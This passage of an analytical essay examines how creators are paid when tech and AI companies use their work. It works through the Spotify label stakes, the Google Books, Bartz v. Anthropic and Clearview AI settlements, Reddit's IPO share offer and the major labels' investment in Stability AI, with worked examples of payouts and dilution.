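Shared ownership can also lower prices by reducing what economists call double marginalization. When a label charges a royalty for each subscriber, its profit becomes part of the service's costs, and the service then adds its own profit. This makes the price too high, for the same reason as when essential catalogues are priced separately.

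In a simple model, one label supplies one service with no other costs, and listeners value a subscription at anything from zero to $20 a month, spread evenly. If the royalty is w, the service earns most by charging halfway between w and $20. It signs up a fraction (20 − w)/40 of listeners and makes a profit of (20 − w)²/80 per potential listener. A label with a stake α therefore earns

w(20 − w)/40 + α(20 − w)²/80

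per potential listener, which is highest when w = 20(1 − α)/(2 − α).

| Label's stake | Royalty per subscriber | Subscription price | Listeners who subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $15.00 | 25% |
| 5% | $9.74 | $14.87 | 26% |
| 20% | $8.89 | $14.44 | 28% |
| 50% | $6.67 | $13.33 | 33% |
| 100% | $0 | $10.00 | 50% |

Full ownership would save subscribers $5 a month, but a 5% stake would save them only 13 cents. A percentage royalty can lower the price more than a small stake does. If the service's only royalty is 55% of its revenue, it earns the most by charging the price that maximizes revenue, which is $10 whatever the percentage. Most streaming contracts already share revenue, although a minimum fee per subscriber can bring back the double mark-up.

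A stake can also make bargaining easier, because the label shares in any profit it leaves to the service. But a stake of about 5%, like the labels' Spotify shares, is too small to reduce the label's demands much, and it gives the label little reason to treat rival services worse.

### What the British regulator found

The UK study allows a partial test of these ideas. By 2022 only Sony and Universal still held Spotify shares, but all three major labels had small interests in other services. All three said they had no undue influence over Spotify's decisions. The Competition and Markets Authority thought the stakes were unlikely to add much to the labels' bargaining power, which came mainly from their recordings.

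That is consistent with the arithmetic for small stakes. But the regulator studied contracts made long after Spotify launched. It didn't measure whether demands for shares had kept other start-ups out of the market, or estimate how a label's stake in Spotify changed the fees the label charged Spotify's rivals.

The Competition and Markets Authority's *Music and streaming market study final report* (2022) found a concentrated market. The three major labels had more than 70% of British streams, and only two independent companies had more than 1% each. The labels barely competed on price when they licensed music to services. Removing most-favoured-nation and similar clauses would have made little difference, because a service would still need every major catalogue.

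Yet the regulator found no substantial and lasting excess profits. It compared the labels' yearly return on the money invested in their British recording businesses with their cost of capital (the return investors require), which averaged 9%. Sony earned less than 10% in every year from 2017 to 2021, and Warner between 10% and 20%. Warner's figure was probably too high because it left out some central costs. The regulator couldn't calculate a believable figure for Universal, so the comparison omits the largest of the three companies.

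Labels face little price competition but don't make unusually high profits, perhaps partly because they spend the extra revenue competing for artists. The average royalty rate in major-label deals with new artists rose from 19.7% in 2012 to 23.3% in 2021. Labels competed hardest for musicians who were already popular or seemed likely to be, so a label that won better terms from a start-up would probably have passed more of the gain to stars than to the average performer.

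The regulator concluded that intervening was unlikely to raise artists' income much. More people were releasing music, old songs competed with new ones, and the top 0.4% of artists accounted for over 60% of streams. Twelve million streams a year might earn an artist about £12,000, and fewer than 1% of artists had that many. A 10% increase would give such an artist only £1,200 more.

Of 75 responses to the regulator's interim findings, 50 opposed its plan not to open a full investigation and five supported it, including those of all three major labels. Merck Mercuriadis, the founder of the song-rights company Hipgnosis, criticised the regulator for not using its powers to fix the problems it had identified, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record labels welcome UK competition authority report on streaming*. Hipgnosis would have gained if songs had received a larger share of streaming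 revenue. The regulator left the division of that revenue to the government because it considered this a question of fairness that competition law could not settle.

Competition among streaming services was healthier, at least for listeners. The usual British subscription stayed at £9.99 a month from 2009 to 2021, a fall of 22% after inflation. By 2021 Spotify was the largest service in Britain, although Teague had predicted in 2012 that it would fail as artists abandoned it. Teague had also written that the major labels partly owned every important streaming service, but by 2021 Spotify's three biggest rivals belonged to Apple, Amazon and Google. Those companies could pay advances in cash and promote their services through their own phones, speakers and app stores. Minimum guarantees and other upfront costs remained a barrier for new companies without these advantages, which might still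 be able to pay only in shares.

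## Class settlements for authors: Google Books and Anthropic

A company that wants to copy millions of books has to pay far more rights holders than a streaming start-up that licenses music from record labels. Some are also hard to find because they have died, gone out of business or forgotten that they hold any rights. In the United States, a class action can cover all of them at once.

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. If the judge agrees that the claims belong together, the lawyers notify the other members of the class, who can opt out and keep the right to sue for themselves. A judge must approve any settlement as "fair, reasonable, and adequate", and the settlement then binds even members who ignored the notice. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* describes how a suit by three authors grew to a class of nearly half a million.

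Most settlements deal only with past conduct. But one that also lets the defendant keep using class members' work acts as a blanket licence from people who never signed one. ASCAP can license only the songs of writers and publishers who have joined, whereas a class settlement can cover every owner who doesn't object.

### The Google Books settlement

In 2004 Google began scanning library books so that users could search their text and see a few lines around each search term. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, and five publishers sued in 2005. Google argued that the project was fair use. In 2008 the two sides agreed on a settlement worth $125 million, according to JURIST's *Federal judge rejects Google Books settlement* (2011).

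At least $45 million of this would go to the owners of books that Google had already scanned, up to $300 per book, according to Midpage's *Authors Guild v. Google Inc*. The minimum was $60 per book. Another $34.5 million would set up a Book Rights Registry, and the remaining $45.5 million would pay the lawyers.

The Registry would have been a collecting society for books. Google could have sold digital copies, offered subscriptions to libraries and run advertisements beside the text, and the Registry would have collected 63% of the revenue and found the copyright owners. Midpage gives the share as 70% because it counts the revenue left after Google deducted 10% for its costs. If an out-of-print book had sold 100 digital copies at $6, its owners would have received $378. For books published since 1987, the author and publisher would normally have split this equally, with $189 going to the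 author.

Google still needed permission to sell books that were in print. But it could sell an out-of-print book unless the owner told it not to, and many of these were "orphan works", whose owners nobody could find. Under the original terms, money that nobody claimed within five years could go toward the Registry's costs and then to other rightsholders, so those who had come forward would gain if the rest stayed missing. An amended agreement in 2009 removed this conflict of interest by appointing an independent trustee for unclaimed books and eventually giving the money to charity.

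### Why the judge rejected it

The Justice Department objected to both versions. In its first filing, in September 2009, it warned that publishers acting together could limit price competition. Publishers Weekly's *Justice Department Says It Still Has Problems with Revised Google Settlement* reported that the department still had antitrust concerns about the amended agreement, which would have made Google "the only competitor in the digital marketplace" with rights to a vast number of books.

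A rival such as Amazon could have bought licences from owners who had registered, but nobody could sell it a licence for an orphan work. To get the same rights as Google, it would have had to copy the books without permission, wait for a class action and hope to settle on similar terms.

According to Consumer Watchdog's *Justice Department Objects to Revised Google Books Settlement*, the U.S. Department of Justice also thought the parties were misusing the class action to set up a future business that went far beyond their dispute. The department did not oppose the digital library itself, and it said in a press release that a properly structured settlement could bring important benefits to society.

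In *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, Judge Chin (2011) rejected the amended settlement because it "would simply go too far". The lawsuit concerned scanning and short extracts, but the settlement would have let Google sell whole books. CEPIC, a federation of picture agencies, quotes his complaint that the settlement rewarded Google for "wholesale copying of copyrighted works without permission". The Regulatory Review's *Federal Judge Rejects Amended Google Books Settlement* (2011) reports that Chin also feared a "de facto monopoly over unclaimed works".

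About 6,800 class members had opted out, and most of the roughly 500 submissions to the court opposed the deal. LLRX's *A Guide For the Perplexed Part IV* argues that this opposition was the decisive ground for the ruling, and that the licence for future use and Google's advantage over competitors mattered mainly because they prompted the opposition. If so, a court might approve a similar licence for AI training if authors supported it. But support alone would not overcome Chin's separate conclusion, quoted in Mondaq's *Court Rejects Google Books Settlement*, that the forward-looking part of the deal "exceeds what the Court may permit under Rule 23", the federal rule on class actions.

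Chin suggested that an opt-in agreement would solve many of the problems. It would also have left out orphan works, since owners who can't be found can't opt in.

The publishers made a separate, confidential settlement with Google in 2012. The authors continued their lawsuit, and in 2013 Chin ruled that the scanning and short extracts were fair use. An appeals court agreed in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. The authors received nothing from Google for the scanning. Under the rejected settlement, they or their publishers would have received at least $60 a book and a share of future sales. But fair use did not let Google sell whole books, which was what it had wanted most from the settlement.

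### Authors with unequal claims

Judge Chin doubted that the people who negotiated the Google deal represented the whole class. According to WIPO's *The Amended Google Book Settlement*, he identified academic authors as a group with different interests. Many scholars write to have their work read and might prefer making it free to receiving a share of sales.

Five months later, an appeals court dealt with this problem more directly in *In re Literary Works in Electronic Databases* (2011). Freelance journalists had sued publishers and database companies for selling their articles online without permission. The proposed settlement was worth at most $18 million, including legal fees, and divided the articles into three categories. Category A covered articles registered with the Copyright Office early enough for their authors to claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of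 financial loss. Category B covered articles registered later, and Category C, by far the largest, covered unregistered articles.

An article in Category A could earn up to $1,500, while many in Category C would earn very little. If the claims and fees came to more than $18 million, the shortfall would come out of Category C first. Suppose $13 million was left after fees, and claims came to $9 million for Categories A and B together and $8 million for Category C. Category C would bear the whole $4 million shortfall and receive $4 million. If all claims were cut in the same proportion, it would receive $6.1 million.

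Claims for unregistered articles were weaker, so lower payments were reasonable. But the court could not tell how much lower they should be, because nobody had bargained for Category C alone. The lead plaintiffs also held registered articles, which gave them a reason to favour Category A. The court therefore overturned the approval and required separate representatives and lawyers for the weaker group. Payments went out only in 2018, 17 years after the first suits.

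An AI licensing pool could have the same conflict. A novelist who registered the copyright in a bestseller can threaten an expensive lawsuit, while a blogger who never registered anything has little leverage. If the novelist's lawyer negotiates for both, the blogger may get only what is left over.

### The Anthropic settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic* began in 2024, when the novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers sued Anthropic. Judge Alsup's June 2025 fair use ruling left the company open to liability for downloading pirated books, but not for training on books it had acquired legally. Alsup then certified a class only for the piracy claims. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that the fair use ruling therefore applies to the three named plaintiffs but not to the other authors and publishers.

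The class covers books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its copyright owner must have registered it with the Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download or fall within three months of publication. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books, of which 482,460 are on the list of qualifying works. The downloads included duplicates, so a larger share of distinct titles qualified than these figures suggest.

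These limits avoided the problem in *Literary Works*, because every listed book had a similar claim and receives the same amount. Authors whose books were unregistered get nothing, but they keep any claims they had. Those claims may be worth little without statutory damages, since an author's provable loss from one pirated copy could be no more than a lost sale. Some authors were excluded because their publishers had failed to register their books. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for this, according to the Authors Guild.

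Statutory damages gave the class much of its bargaining power. The ordinary minimum is $750 a work and the maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000, so a court could have awarded from $362 million to $72 billion for the listed books. A 2.1% chance of the maximum award would have had an expected value of $1.5 billion, the sum Anthropic agreed to pay, but a verdict that large might not have survived an appeal. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*, the authors' lawyer Justin Nelson called the deal a "home run", since the class could have received nothing after a trial.

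Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the Anthropic settlement final approval on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By April, claimants had filed claims for 91.3% of the books. Only 350 valid opt-out requests arrived on time, covering 1,802 works, compared with about 6,800 opt-outs in the Google case.

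The agreement settles claims over past downloading and copying of the listed books. It does not settle claims over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onwards, or over its models' outputs. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and gets no licence for future training. Authors receive no royalties or shares. Some objectors had asked for licensing schemes, credit in Claude's answers or the deletion of models, but the judge considered these requests outside the settlement's scope.

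The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the books as having been used to train Claude. But Anthropic states in the settlement that no part of the two pirate libraries was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The payment of roughly $3,000 per book therefore reflects the risk of a piracy trial and is a poor guide to the price of a training licence.

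### Who gets the $1.5 billion

The lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund, or $300 million, and later for 12.5%. Martínez-Olguín instead awarded them $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund. She took what their hours would cost at normal rates, $27.1 million, and multiplied it by 3.75 to reflect the risk and the result. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) calculates that the award is about $2,953 an hour. The three lead plaintiffs received $15,000 each for their work on the case.

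About $1.38 billion is left after fees, expenses and a reserve for administration. The novelist Courtney Milan divided this among the 440,490 claimed works and got $3,127.28 for each (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). Cutting the fees from $300 million to $101.6 million added about $450 to each book's payment.

Nobody claimed the other works, about 42,000 of them. Owners of these works who didn't opt out lost the right to sue over the past copying and got no money. If every listed work had been claimed, the payment would have been about $2,855, roughly $270 less than it was. The Google settlement would have had a similar effect under its original terms, but Anthropic gains no right to sell the missing owners' books.

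An author who self-published a book, or has regained the rights from a publisher, keeps the full amount. For most other books, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default, and co-authors divide the author's half. Payments for textbooks are split according to their contracts, and other claimants can also choose a contractual split.

| Who owns the rights | Total for each author | First instalment for each author |
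|---|---|---|
| One author, no publisher | $3,127 | $2,204 |
| One author and a publisher | $1,564 | $1,102 |
| Two authors and a publisher | $782 | $551 |

The equal split was controversial from the start. According to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Alsup worried that trade groups for authors and publishers would agree on a single division regardless of individual contracts. Many contracts split the proceeds of copyright suits equally, and half is far more than an author usually receives from the sale of a book. But a publisher collects its half on every title it still controls. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, which at $1,500 each would bring it about $21 million.

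Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reported in September that many authors had found incorrect claims by their publishers on their books' payments. According to the Authors Guild, several publishers had claimed 100% by mistake and were correcting the error. Disputes that the parties can't resolve themselves go to a court-appointed special master, whose decisions can't be appealed. Two objectors feared that this process would favour publishers, but the judge found no reason to replace the special master.

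The settlement has a clear advantage over the labels' Spotify payouts because the administrator pays each claimant directly. The author's half doesn't pass through the publisher's royalty accounts, where the publisher might have counted it against an unearned advance. An author who filed no claim can also receive money if a co-owner's claim names them.

Three appeals followed the approval, two of them from law firms seeking a share of the fees. *Publishers’ Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) predicted that the first appeal would not delay payment. The third, from a class member, challenged the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. None of the appeals prevented the first payments, which the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website scheduled for the week of November 23, 2026.

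That instalment was $2,203.56 per undisputed work, about 70% of the total. Milan was among the first to confirm receiving the money, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic had to pay the last $450 million, plus interest, within 30 days of its stock market listing on November 19, so authors were still waiting for the remaining 30% in early December. Disputed claims will take longer.

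### One payment or a continuing share

Anthropic's public listing brought forward the last payment but did not increase it, because the authors had settled for a fixed sum. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, reports that some authors consider the sum small compensation for a continuing threat from AI companies.

A continuing share of sales isn't necessarily worth more than a one-time payment. Under the Google settlement, an author who split the 63% equally with a publisher would have received 31.5% of sales. A book would have needed almost $5,000 in sales to earn its author the $1,564 that a typical Anthropic claim pays. At $6 a copy, that is more than 800 copies, and few out-of-print books sell that many.

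However, Google's deal would have given authors a reason to help the service succeed. An author might have corrected ownership records or left a book on sale because each purchase brought in money. Anthropic's payment gives authors no such reason to help the company, and they have the same reason as before to sue over outputs that compete with their books.

Giving creators a large share of revenue can discourage a company from investing. Suppose an improvement costs C and creators receive a fraction s of all revenue. The company profits only if the extra revenue is more than C/(1 − s). At 63%, a $1 million improvement has to bring in more than $2.7 million. At 5%, it needs about $1.05 million, and after a one-time payment $1 million is enough. A one-time payment therefore lets the company invest in anything that covers its cost, but the company also keeps all the later gains.

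The two settlements would also affect competition differently. Google would have paid a percentage of revenue, which costs a small company less than a large one. Damages for piracy depend on how many books a company took, and a start-up that had copied the same books as Anthropic could not have paid $1.5 billion. But the Google deal would have protected Google from competitors, while the Anthropic settlement gives no company exclusive rights.

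AI developers now have a strong reason to avoid pirated books, but not necessarily to buy licences. If second-hand copies cost $10 each, a developer could buy all 482,460 listed books for $4.8 million, plus the cost of scanning them. Under Alsup's ruling it could then train on them, and the authors would earn nothing from the second-hand sales. Another court may disagree, and class members can still sue Anthropic over training it has done since August 2025.

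## Shares for everyone in a database: the Clearview AI settlement

Unlike Anthropic, which had enough money to pay authors $1.5 billion, the facial-recognition start-up Clearview AI could not pay even tens of millions of dollars to the people whose photographs it had copied, according to the mediator in their lawsuit. The plaintiffs' lawyers instead accepted a claim on 23% of the company's value. The settlement is the closest test so far of giving people equity in an AI company that took their material. An appeals court cancelled its approval in July 2026, though not because of the equity.

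The claims were about privacy, not copyright. Clearview's software copied photographs from Facebook, Venmo and other public websites and measured the faces in them. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. The database held about 3 billion images in early 2020, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025). In *Injury Equity* (2025), a law review comment on the case, Margaret Schaack puts the number at 50 billion by mid-2024.

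Clearview's method resembles the way many AI developers gather training data. It copied photographs from the open web without asking, and took them from so many people that it could have done without any one person's pictures. However, Clearview doesn't generate pictures, and the people who sued it appeared in the photographs but often hadn't taken them.

### What the class would have received

The class was everyone who had lived in the United States since July 2017 and whose face was in the database. Its members would not have owned any shares or had any votes. They would have had a right to a payment, which could come about in four ways:

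- If Clearview listed on the stock market, it would pay the class the value of a 23% stake at the offering price.
- If it merged with another company or sold itself, it would pay what the owner of a 23% stake would have received.
- A "settlement master", a retired judge acting for the class, could sell the right to payment to an outside buyer at a commercially reasonable price.
- Until September 30, 2027, the settlement master could instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval.

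The 23% was based on Clearview's ownership on September 6, 2023, and later investments would dilute it as they diluted the founders' holdings. For example, if Clearview had 100 million shares on that date, the class's payment would depend on the value of 23 million of them. If an investor then bought 25 million new shares, the class's stake would fall to 18.4%. As with the labels' Spotify shares, the smaller percentage may not be worth less money.

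Schaack sees a greater danger in preferred shares, which investors in start-ups often demand and which entitle them to money from a sale before the founders get any. If the new investor had a right to the first $60 million and Clearview sold for $100 million, only $40 million would be left for the original 100 million shares. The class would get $9.2 million instead of $18.4 million. Treating the class the same as the founders would not help, since the founders would lose out in the same way.

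### From $225 million to a payment per person

An outside valuation in early 2024 put Clearview at about $225 million, which made the 23% stake worth $51.75 million. In *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion and Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Approval*, the class's lawyers, Loevy, Kanovitz and Hanson (2024), promised to ask for no more than 39.1% of the fund, plus their costs. At that valuation, the maximum fee would have been $20.2 million, leaving about $31.5 million before costs and small awards to the lead plaintiffs.

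Under the settlement, each claimant from Illinois would receive ten portions of this money, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia five, and every other claimant one. Illinois has a law that expressly forbids companies to collect biometric data, such as face measurements, without written consent. It sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The claims from the other three states relied on laws that no court had yet applied to facial recognition in a final judgment, and claims from the rest of the country were weaker still.

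The settlement's administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. The table assumes 100,000, with an invented mix of claimants' states. Together, these claimants would hold 400,000 portions, each worth about $79.

| Where claimants lived | Claimants | Portions each | Payment each | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 20,000 | 10 | $788 | $15.8 million |
| California, New York or Virginia | 30,000 | 5 | $394 | $11.8 million |
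| Elsewhere | 50,000 | 1 | $79 | $3.9 million |

Half of these claimants would share an eighth of the money. An equal division would have given everyone $315.

Even a payment of $79 depended on most people not filing a claim. Clearview doesn't know the names of the people in its database, so the administrator couldn't write to them and relied mainly on online advertisements. The administrator estimated that fewer than one American adult in a thousand filed a valid claim. If 100 million people had claimed equal shares, each would have received 32 cents. The Anthropic settlement, which had a list of books and their owners, drew claims for 91.3% of the works.

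The lawyers' share was also much larger than in the Anthropic case, where the judge awarded 6.8% of the fund. At that rate, each Clearview claimant would have received about 50% more. But the Clearview lawyers would be paid only if and when the class was, from the same uncertain fund. Schaack considers this a good sign, because lawyers who thought the stake worthless would have asked for cash.

The revenue option was probably worth much less than the stake. Clearview would have needed sales of $304 million in about two and a half years, or $120 million a year, for 17% of its revenue to reach $51.75 million by the deadline. If Clearview took in $20 million a year, the option would yield $8.6 million, and a claimant with a single portion would get about $13. The trial judge approved the settlement without examining Clearview's actual revenue, which is confidential.

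### Why the lawyers accepted equity

A first round of talks failed in 2022 because the plaintiffs wanted a large payment that Clearview said it couldn't make. If Illinois law had entitled just one million residents to $1,000 each, the company would have owed $1 billion, more than four times its estimated value.

A start-up's valuation reflects the profits its investors hope for, and the company may have little cash, which is how Clearview could be worth $225 million and still be unable to pay $50 million. Clearview showed the mediator, the retired judge Wayne Andersen, that it might not have enough money to get through a trial. Some of its lenders also had a claim on its technology that would come before the class's in a bankruptcy. The states that opposed the settlement suspected that Clearview's finances were better than it claimed, but they had not seen the confidential accounts that convinced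 Andersen.

When talks resumed in 2023, both sides accepted that any deal would have to include equity, and they argued for months over the percentage. Too large a stake would have deterred the new investors Clearview needed, making the stake worth less.

Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman, who approved the settlement in March 2025, compared it favourably with other cases under the Illinois law. Facebook's $650 million settlement was less than 1% of its market value, and Google's $100 million was about 0.01%. These percentages are a good measure of the burden on each company but not of what its victims received, since Facebook's payment was more than twelve times the estimated value of the Clearview stake.

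### The objections

The court received only 16 objections from class members, and 1,008 people opted out. But 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the deal. They wrote in a filing that it had "severe flaws that undermine consumers' fundamental right to privacy", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024).

One complaint was that class members had to decide whether to give up their claims without knowing what the stake would be worth, or whether it would ever pay out, since Clearview might never list or find a buyer. Clearview could also lose business or pay fines because of the conduct that had harmed them. In October 2026 it was fighting a fine from Britain's privacy regulator, and Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argued an order to delete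 data could end its business. An order protecting some people's faces could therefore wipe out a payment meant to compensate others for the same practice.

Objectors also complained that the settlement put no new limits on Clearview. Its 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had already barred it from selling access to most private companies, but it could go on collecting photographs and serving the police. According to Schaack, police searches doubled to two million a year by June 2024.

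Some people objected to the equity itself because they would be paid more if Clearview spread further. An objector named Lee told the court, "I want the bad behavior to be stopped", and did not care if the company went bankrupt. Many illustrators and authors feel the same way about generative AI, so shares would not satisfy them.

There is also a good argument for giving people a stake. Each new customer may invade the same people's privacy again, so the harm grows with the company, and Schaack notes that the value of a stake does too. For a creator, shares in an AI developer could work like insurance, paying most if the developer's products take over the creator's market. But the payments would have to be far larger than Clearview's, since $394 would do little for an illustrator who loses $5,000 a year in commissions.

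### Schaack's tests and an internal market

Schaack concluded that the court should not have approved the deal as it stood, although some settlement in equity might have been acceptable. She argued that judges should reject equity settlements unless the parties can show that the company faces a real and imminent risk of bankruptcy, that the stake is likely to be worth more than the class would recover in bankruptcy, and that no safer kind of payment would work. She added that courts should have independent experts in start-up investing check the valuation, and should insist on some limits on the company's conduct.

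These tests would stop a healthy company from using its victims as a cheap source of credit. But they would also limit equity settlements to companies close to failure. Anthropic could pay cash, so under these tests the authors who sued it could not have received shares even if they had wanted them. Creators who want to share in the success of the largest AI developers would have to negotiate for shares as part of a licensing deal, which doesn't need a judge's approval.

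Schaack also proposed an internal market in which class members could sell their portions to one another. Someone who needed money, or felt uneasy about profiting from Clearview, could leave without forcing the company to pay early. A claimant from Ohio who might receive $79 in several years could accept $30 now from another claimant willing to wait.

Schaack would keep outside investors out of this market, at least at first. An investor who bought up many claims could press the settlement master to act in the investor's interest, and others might encourage lawsuits against start-ups just to acquire stakes in them. Yet a market limited to claimants might have few buyers, and they would have to guess at the price because most information about Clearview's finances is secret. With portions worth $79 or less, the cost of running the market could use up much of the benefit.

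### What the appeals court decided

Two people who belonged only to the nationwide class, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed. On July 13, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit vacated (cancelled) the approval. The three judges found "no inherent substantive problems" with either the equity stake or the lack of limits on Clearview's conduct, Judge Hamilton (2026) wrote for the panel in *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*.

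The stake's value was uncertain, but the judges reasoned that it could rise as well as fall, and that the alternative was a serious risk of bankruptcy rather than a guaranteed payment. They took the moral objection seriously but thought its weight depended on the strength of the class's privacy claims. The objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. The judges left the wider question of whether to allow such a business to legislators. This part of the ruling may not apply to a company whose current conduct is clearly illegal.

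The approval failed because of how the parties had divided the money. Every class representative who supported the deal came from one of the four favoured states, and no lawyer had represented only people from the rest of the country. The judges relied on *In re Literary Works*, the freelance journalists' case in which owners of unregistered articles had no negotiator of their own. They thought the 10:5:1 ratio might well be reasonable, but they could not tell because the people receiving one portion had not been separately represented. Equal portions would have been unfair to Illinois residents, whose claims were stronger.

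Hamilton also called it a potential "red flag" that all eight original representatives had refused the deal and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others. The lawyers had blamed strategic disagreements with the original representatives' own attorneys. If a new settlement follows, the trial judge must look into those reasons. If its terms are similar, the judge must also examine Clearview's accounts and estimate what the revenue option is worth.

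The ruling sent the parties back to negotiations, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*. They could agree on very different terms, but if they keep the old ones, the delay could cost the class money, because the 17% applies only to revenue earned after final approval. If the new approval came in March 2027 and the September deadline stayed the same, the 17% would cover six months of sales instead of thirty. To avoid that, the class's lawyers would need to move one of those dates.

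### Offers to citizens and users

Some proposals for sharing ownership of AI companies would include creators without singling them out. In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and distributing the proceeds, along with money from a land tax, to all adult Americans. A novelist whose books had trained a model would receive the same amount as someone who had published nothing. This would avoid disputes over whose work mattered most, but it would not pay creators for their work, and those outside the United States would get nothing.

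Reddit, a discussion website that licenses its users' posts to AI developers, made a different kind of offer when it listed on the stock market in March 2024. It set aside about 8% of the shares on sale for users, volunteer moderators and some people connected with the company, and gave priority to users who had contributed more. Users had to pay the full offering price of $34 a share, so those with no savings to invest gained nothing from the offer, even if they had written thousands of posts. The shares closed at $50.44 on the first day, giving a user who had bought 100 of them for $3,400 a paper gain of $1,644.

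Reddit offered a chance to buy shares, whereas Clearview's class would have received its stake in return for giving up legal claims. An AI developer could describe either arrangement as making creators part-owners. But for creators with little money, only free shares, or a warrant they could use without paying cash first, would be much help.

### What a creators' stake would need

A million creators can't each monitor a private company, so someone would have to hold the stake for them. Clearview's settlement master could inspect the company's books, interview its managers twice a year and find out the prices of private share sales. He also had a legal duty to act in the class's interest. But the appointee, Sidney Schenkier, was a retired magistrate judge, and Schaack doubted that this background had prepared him enough to judge a start-up's prospects. Schaack suggested a team like those that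 run asbestos trusts, which bankrupt manufacturers set up to pay people their products made ill.

Asbestos trusts also deal with people who fall ill years later, and the law requires a separate representative for them when a trust is set up. A creators' trust would have later claimants too. If it divided its entire stake among the creators whose works trained this year's model, it would have nothing left for those whose works trained the next one. The later group could sue for new shares, but that would dilute the first group's holding.

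The appeals judges thought the settlement master should probably take the 17% of revenue just before the option expired if the stake had not yet paid out. A careful trustee for creators might likewise give up a share in the company's long-term growth for a smaller but certain sum. If creators wanted to keep their shares for decades, the trust's rules would have to let the trustee take that risk.

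Votes are less useful to shareholders with a small stake. In an earlier case, *Uhl v. Thoroughbred*, about 58,000 people with land along a railway received all the shares in a new telecommunications company, with votes, so they could control it. Creators with only 2% of an AI developer would gain more from a contract that kept their percentage constant or stopped the company from issuing preferred shares without their trustee's consent.

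Protecting the class's stake from dilution would leave the other owners with less. If Clearview sold a fifth of itself to a new investor, the founders and other owners outside the class would normally go from 77% to 61.6%. If the class had to stay at 23%, they would fall to 57%. They would therefore want to give the class a smaller initial stake.

Creators would also need a way to turn shares into cash. The trustee could sell the whole stake when the company listed, or sell a fixed part each year and pay out the proceeds. Selling in parts would spread the risk of selling at a bad time. With Spotify, artists had no say over when their record labels sold. A company with plenty of cash could also guarantee a minimum price. In a 1989 settlement, TSO Financial gave investors who had sued it $2.1 million in stock and promised to make up the difference unless the price stayed at $12 or more for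 ten days in a row at some point in the next four years. The largest AI developers could afford such a promise, though Clearview could not have.

Finally, the trust would need a rule for dividing the money, and the people with the weakest claims would have to help write it. In an American class action, they would need their own representatives, as in *Literary Works*. The appeals court limited this somewhat by not requiring a separate representative for each of the other 46 states. A trust that creators joined voluntarily would not have to follow class-action rules, so it would need its own way of giving members with weak claims a say.

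## Record companies and studios as shareholders in AI firms

The three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, became shareholders in Stability AI on August 25, 2026, when they joined a $76 million funding round alongside the games publisher Electronic Arts and several investment firms. Stability AI is best known for its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but it also makes music models. Universal had agreed in October 2025 to develop AI music tools with Stability AI, and Warner announced its own partnership a month later, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI*.

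Stability AI (2026) named the investors but not how much each paid. The labels together must have invested less than the full $76 million, because eight other investors took part. The company also didn't disclose its valuation (The Next Web, *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA*), so outsiders can't calculate the labels' percentages. At a valuation of $500 million, for example, $5 million would buy 1%.

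The announcement contains nothing about sharing any gain with musicians. Universal's promise to pay its artists when it sells stock applied to its shares in Spotify.

### Shares bought and shares granted

Spotify gave the labels shares for almost nothing because it needed their recordings. When a label instead pays the market price for shares in an AI company, its artists give up nothing and the label risks its own money. The artists then have no stronger claim to a share of the profit than they would if the label had bought an office building.

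A deal can also combine a licence with an investment. Suppose a label licenses its catalogue to an AI company and pays $5 million for shares that other investors would buy for $8 million. The $3 million discount is in effect a payment for music. If the label owes its artists 28% of such payments, they should get $840,000. If the label treats the whole deal as an investment, the artists get nothing.

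Investors in the same funding round usually pay the same price per share. Coatue and Greycroft, two investment firms with no music to license, joined the Stability AI round, so the labels probably did not get a large hidden discount. But a label could have accepted a lower fee in a separate licence in return for the chance to invest.

A label that owns shares in an AI company has the same interest in the company's growth however it got them. In May 2026 Stability AI released Stable Audio 3.0, a family of music models that it says it trained on fully licensed data. Anyone can download the models and run them privately, where nobody can count the songs they produce. A per-song royalty would not cover this use, but a shareholder could still profit if the free models attracted customers to the company's paid services.

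### From lawsuits to licences

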